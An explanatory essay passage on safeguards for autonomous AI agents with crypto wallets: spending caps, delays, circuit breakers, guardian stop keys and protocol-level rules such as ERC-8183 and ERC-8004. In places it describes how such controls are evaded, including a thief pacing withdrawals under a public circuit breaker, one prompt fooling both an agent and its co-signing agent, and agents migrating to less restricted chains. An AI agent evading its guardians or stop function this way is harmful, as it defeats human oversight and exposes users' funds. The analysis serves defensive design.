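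Without a cap, the agent could lose all $50,000 within a minute. With the cap, it sends $200 on Friday, then another $200 soon after midnight on each of the next three days. The developer notices on Monday at 9 a.m., and the third guardian signs the pause at 2 p.m. The agent has lost $800, or 1.6% of its treasury. In general:

largest loss = daily cap × number of calendar days before the pause

If nobody had noticed for 30 days, the loss would have reached $6,000. The cap gives people time to respond, but someone still has to notice the loss.

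A time delay could have prevented the entire loss. If the contract had held every payment to a new recipient for 72 hours, the first transfer would have been due at 6 p.m. on Monday, four hours after the pause. But an agent whose host failed on Friday night would also have to wait until Monday evening to pay a new host. The developer could avoid this by approving some backup hosts in advance.

A circuit breaker might help less than it seems to. Suppose the contract pauses itself whenever the agent tries to spend more than $100 in an hour. This would stop a thief who tried to take $200 at once. But the contract's code is public, so a thief who read it could take $100 an hour up to the agent's daily cap and still get $800 by Monday. Circuit breakers work better against sudden faults, such as a bug that pays the same invoice 50 times.

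These limits also affect honest users. Under the $200 cap, the agent could not buy a $500 annual subscription in one payment, even if that was cheaper than paying monthly. A higher cap would allow the purchase but increase the possible loss.

More importantly, a cap protects the agent's money better than it protects other people, because an agent can send thousands of fraudulent messages for a few dollars. But if a victim pays into the capped contract, the cap limits how fast the agent can move the money. The agent in the Lyon example would need at least 25 days to move the buyer's 5,000 USDC, which might give the buyer time to get it frozen.

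Marino and Juels stress that safeguards often have to be in place before an agent gets access to a blockchain. A legislature could therefore regulate companies that make wallet software for agents. Coinbase's AgentKit, for example, lets an agent create wallets, transfer tokens and deploy contracts. If such toolkits came with a cap on by default, many developers would leave it on, though someone determined to avoid it could use software without one.

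They also suggest that a second, trusted AI agent could co-sign payments. It could respond while the guardians are asleep. But an instruction that fools the first agent might fool the second too. The IC3 survey notes that AI models tend to fail in similar ways, and that prompts that defeat one model's safeguards often work on others. The second agent would be a better check if it used a different model and saw the proposed payment but not the messages that led to it.

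### When somebody steals a stop key

The strongest practical objection to a stop function is that it creates a new target. A thief who controls it could freeze an honest agent and demand a ransom, and a government could order guardians to stop an agent that criticizes it.

The risk of a thief misusing the power to pause an agent depends heavily on how many guardians must sign. Suppose each guardian has a 2% chance of losing control of their key in a given year, independently of the others. If one person holds the only key, the chance that a thief could pause the agent is 1 in 50. If three of five guardians must sign, the chance falls to about 1 in 13,000. Letting any one of the five pause the agent would be fastest in an emergency, but it would raise the chance to nearly 1 in 10.

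The real risk is higher when guardians share a weakness. All five might use the same faulty wallet program, or one person might secretly control three of the keys. A regulator could require guardians to belong to separate organisations, though this would make a small project more expensive to run.

A builder can also limit what someone can do with a stolen key. The contract could let any guardian pause payments for 24 hours but require three signatures to extend the pause. A thief with one key could then interrupt the agent for a day but could not take its money. The agent would need some prepaid computing to survive the interruption. This design addresses much of the fear builders expressed about human operators stealing deposits. It does less for people who worry about censorship, because three guardians could still obey an unjust order.

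### Rules built into protocols

Hu and Rong propose building rules into the systems that agents have to use. They draw on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who argued that four things regulate behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture. A town that wants drivers to slow down can set a speed limit, rely on neighbours' disapproval, charge drivers for using the road or build a speed bump, which works even on drivers who have never read the law. On the internet, Lessig's architecture is computer code.

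Hu and Rong are right that a rule in code works even on an agent that has no owner. But they exaggerate when they argue that architecture is the only one of the four that acts directly on decentralized AI, since a legal order also affects an agent whose suppliers obey it.

Hu and Rong also borrow a distinction from the philosopher John Searle. A regulative rule governs something people could do anyway, as a parking ban does. A constitutive rule defines the activity itself, as the rules of chess define a legal move. A driver can park illegally and get a fine, but a chess player who moves a rook diagonally has not made a chess move. Hu and Rong want constitutive rules, under which a forbidden transaction fails.

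Their example is ERC-8183, a draft Ethereum standard for hiring agents. A customer's payment goes into a smart contract, which holds it until an evaluator confirms that the work is acceptable. Developers can add further conditions, called hooks. One hook could check an agent's reputation score before the customer's money enters the contract and cancel the deal if the score is too low. This arrangement would protect a customer from an agent that takes payment and delivers nothing, as in Lyon, if the evaluator is honest.

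Critics of this approach point out that people still have to write and maintain protocols, so the law would have to regulate those people. Hu and Rong accept this, but reply that the law would regulate a small number of chip makers, standards bodies and blockchain developers instead of countless anonymous people who launch agents, and that the code would then apply the rule to each transaction.

The blacklist in a regulated stablecoin already works much like this. A legislature gives a company an order, and the company's contract rejects the payment. The practical difference between regulating suppliers and regulating protocols is therefore smaller than Hu and Rong's theory suggests. The difference is clearest when no company runs the protocol and regulators have to persuade a community to adopt the rule.

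### Why registration is voluntary

Hu and Rong's other example is ERC-8004, the standard for registering agents. It has registries for identities, customer ratings, and checks on an agent's work. Some of these checks are cryptographic and don't reveal how the agent did the work.

Hu and Rong write that this makes unidentified action impossible, but that is true only inside the registry, where an unregistered agent cannot collect ratings. Ethereum still processes the agent's payments, because validators don't check whether the sender is registered in ERC-8004. Hu and Rong acknowledge that both draft standards govern only agents that choose to use them.

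Ethereum's developers could not easily require only agents to register, because a program's signature looks the same as a person's. They would have to require everyone to register, and people could no longer open an address without permission.

Businesses could create a strong incentive to register without changing Ethereum. If hosts served only registered agents, an agent that needed a server would have to register. An agent that trades with its own money on its owner's computer would still have little reason to register.

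Registration also gives customers limited information about an agent. ERC-8004 does not require an agent to name a human owner. The IC3 survey warns that a blockchain can preserve false claims, that ratings favour established agents, and that customers may not know whom to blame when, for example, one of several agents leaks their private data. A trusted authority could check the entries, but users would then depend on a central body, which the registry's designers wanted to avoid. That dependence could help a regulator, who would be able to identify and locate the authority.

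### Copying a protocol without its rules

Anyone can copy an open-source protocol, delete a rule and publish the result. A developer who dislikes ERC-8183's evaluator could deploy a similar contract that pays immediately. Hu and Rong call the wider problem "enforcement migration", in which agents move to blockchains with fewer restrictions.

A copy of the code does not come with the original's users and money. If developers copied all of Ethereum, including its balances, every address would appear to hold the same USDC on both chains. But Circle has only one set of dollars to back those tokens, so it would have to choose which chain's tokens to honour, and most businesses would probably follow its choice. A copied hiring contract would start with no customers, although an agent that brought its own could use it immediately.

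Protocol rules are most effective when they control access to something that is hard to copy, such as dollar reserves, specialised chips or a large group of customers. They are weakest against agents that trade only with one another in ether, though even those agents would need to buy computing power from someone.

### Who has the authority to write the rules?

A building code can require fire exits because an elected government authorizes it. Hu and Rong argue that decentralized AI breaks this link to public authority. Its software may keep enforcing a rule that no public body approved. They set four conditions that such rules should meet.

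- Legitimacy: the people who make the rule need a recognised right to make it. A DAO vote may not be enough, because people without tokens have no say in it.
- Contestability: people affected by a rule need a way to challenge and change it. Hu and Rong suggest upgrade procedures and rules that expire unless somebody renews them.
- Transparency: the public needs a plain explanation of what the rule does and which compromises its designers made. Publishing the source code is not enough.
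- Non-domination: no designer, investor or group of operators should be able to use the protocol to exercise arbitrary power over others.

These conditions can conflict. Suppose a protocol blocks payments to addresses on a list of known fraudsters. If nobody can edit the list, an innocent person on it has no remedy, but if a committee can edit it, the committee could add its critics. An appeals body with members from outside the committee would help, but somebody would have to appoint those members.

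A national legislature has a better claim to legitimacy than a group of programmers, but only within its own country. If the United States required Ethereum's developers to block certain agents, the rule would also bind users in Brazil and Kenya, who had no vote on it. Developers elsewhere might refuse to adopt it, or their own governments might order the opposite. Hu and Rong accept that no existing proposal meets all four conditions. They also warn of "technocratic capture", in which the few people who understand a protocol well enough to change it end up making political decisions for everyone who uses it.
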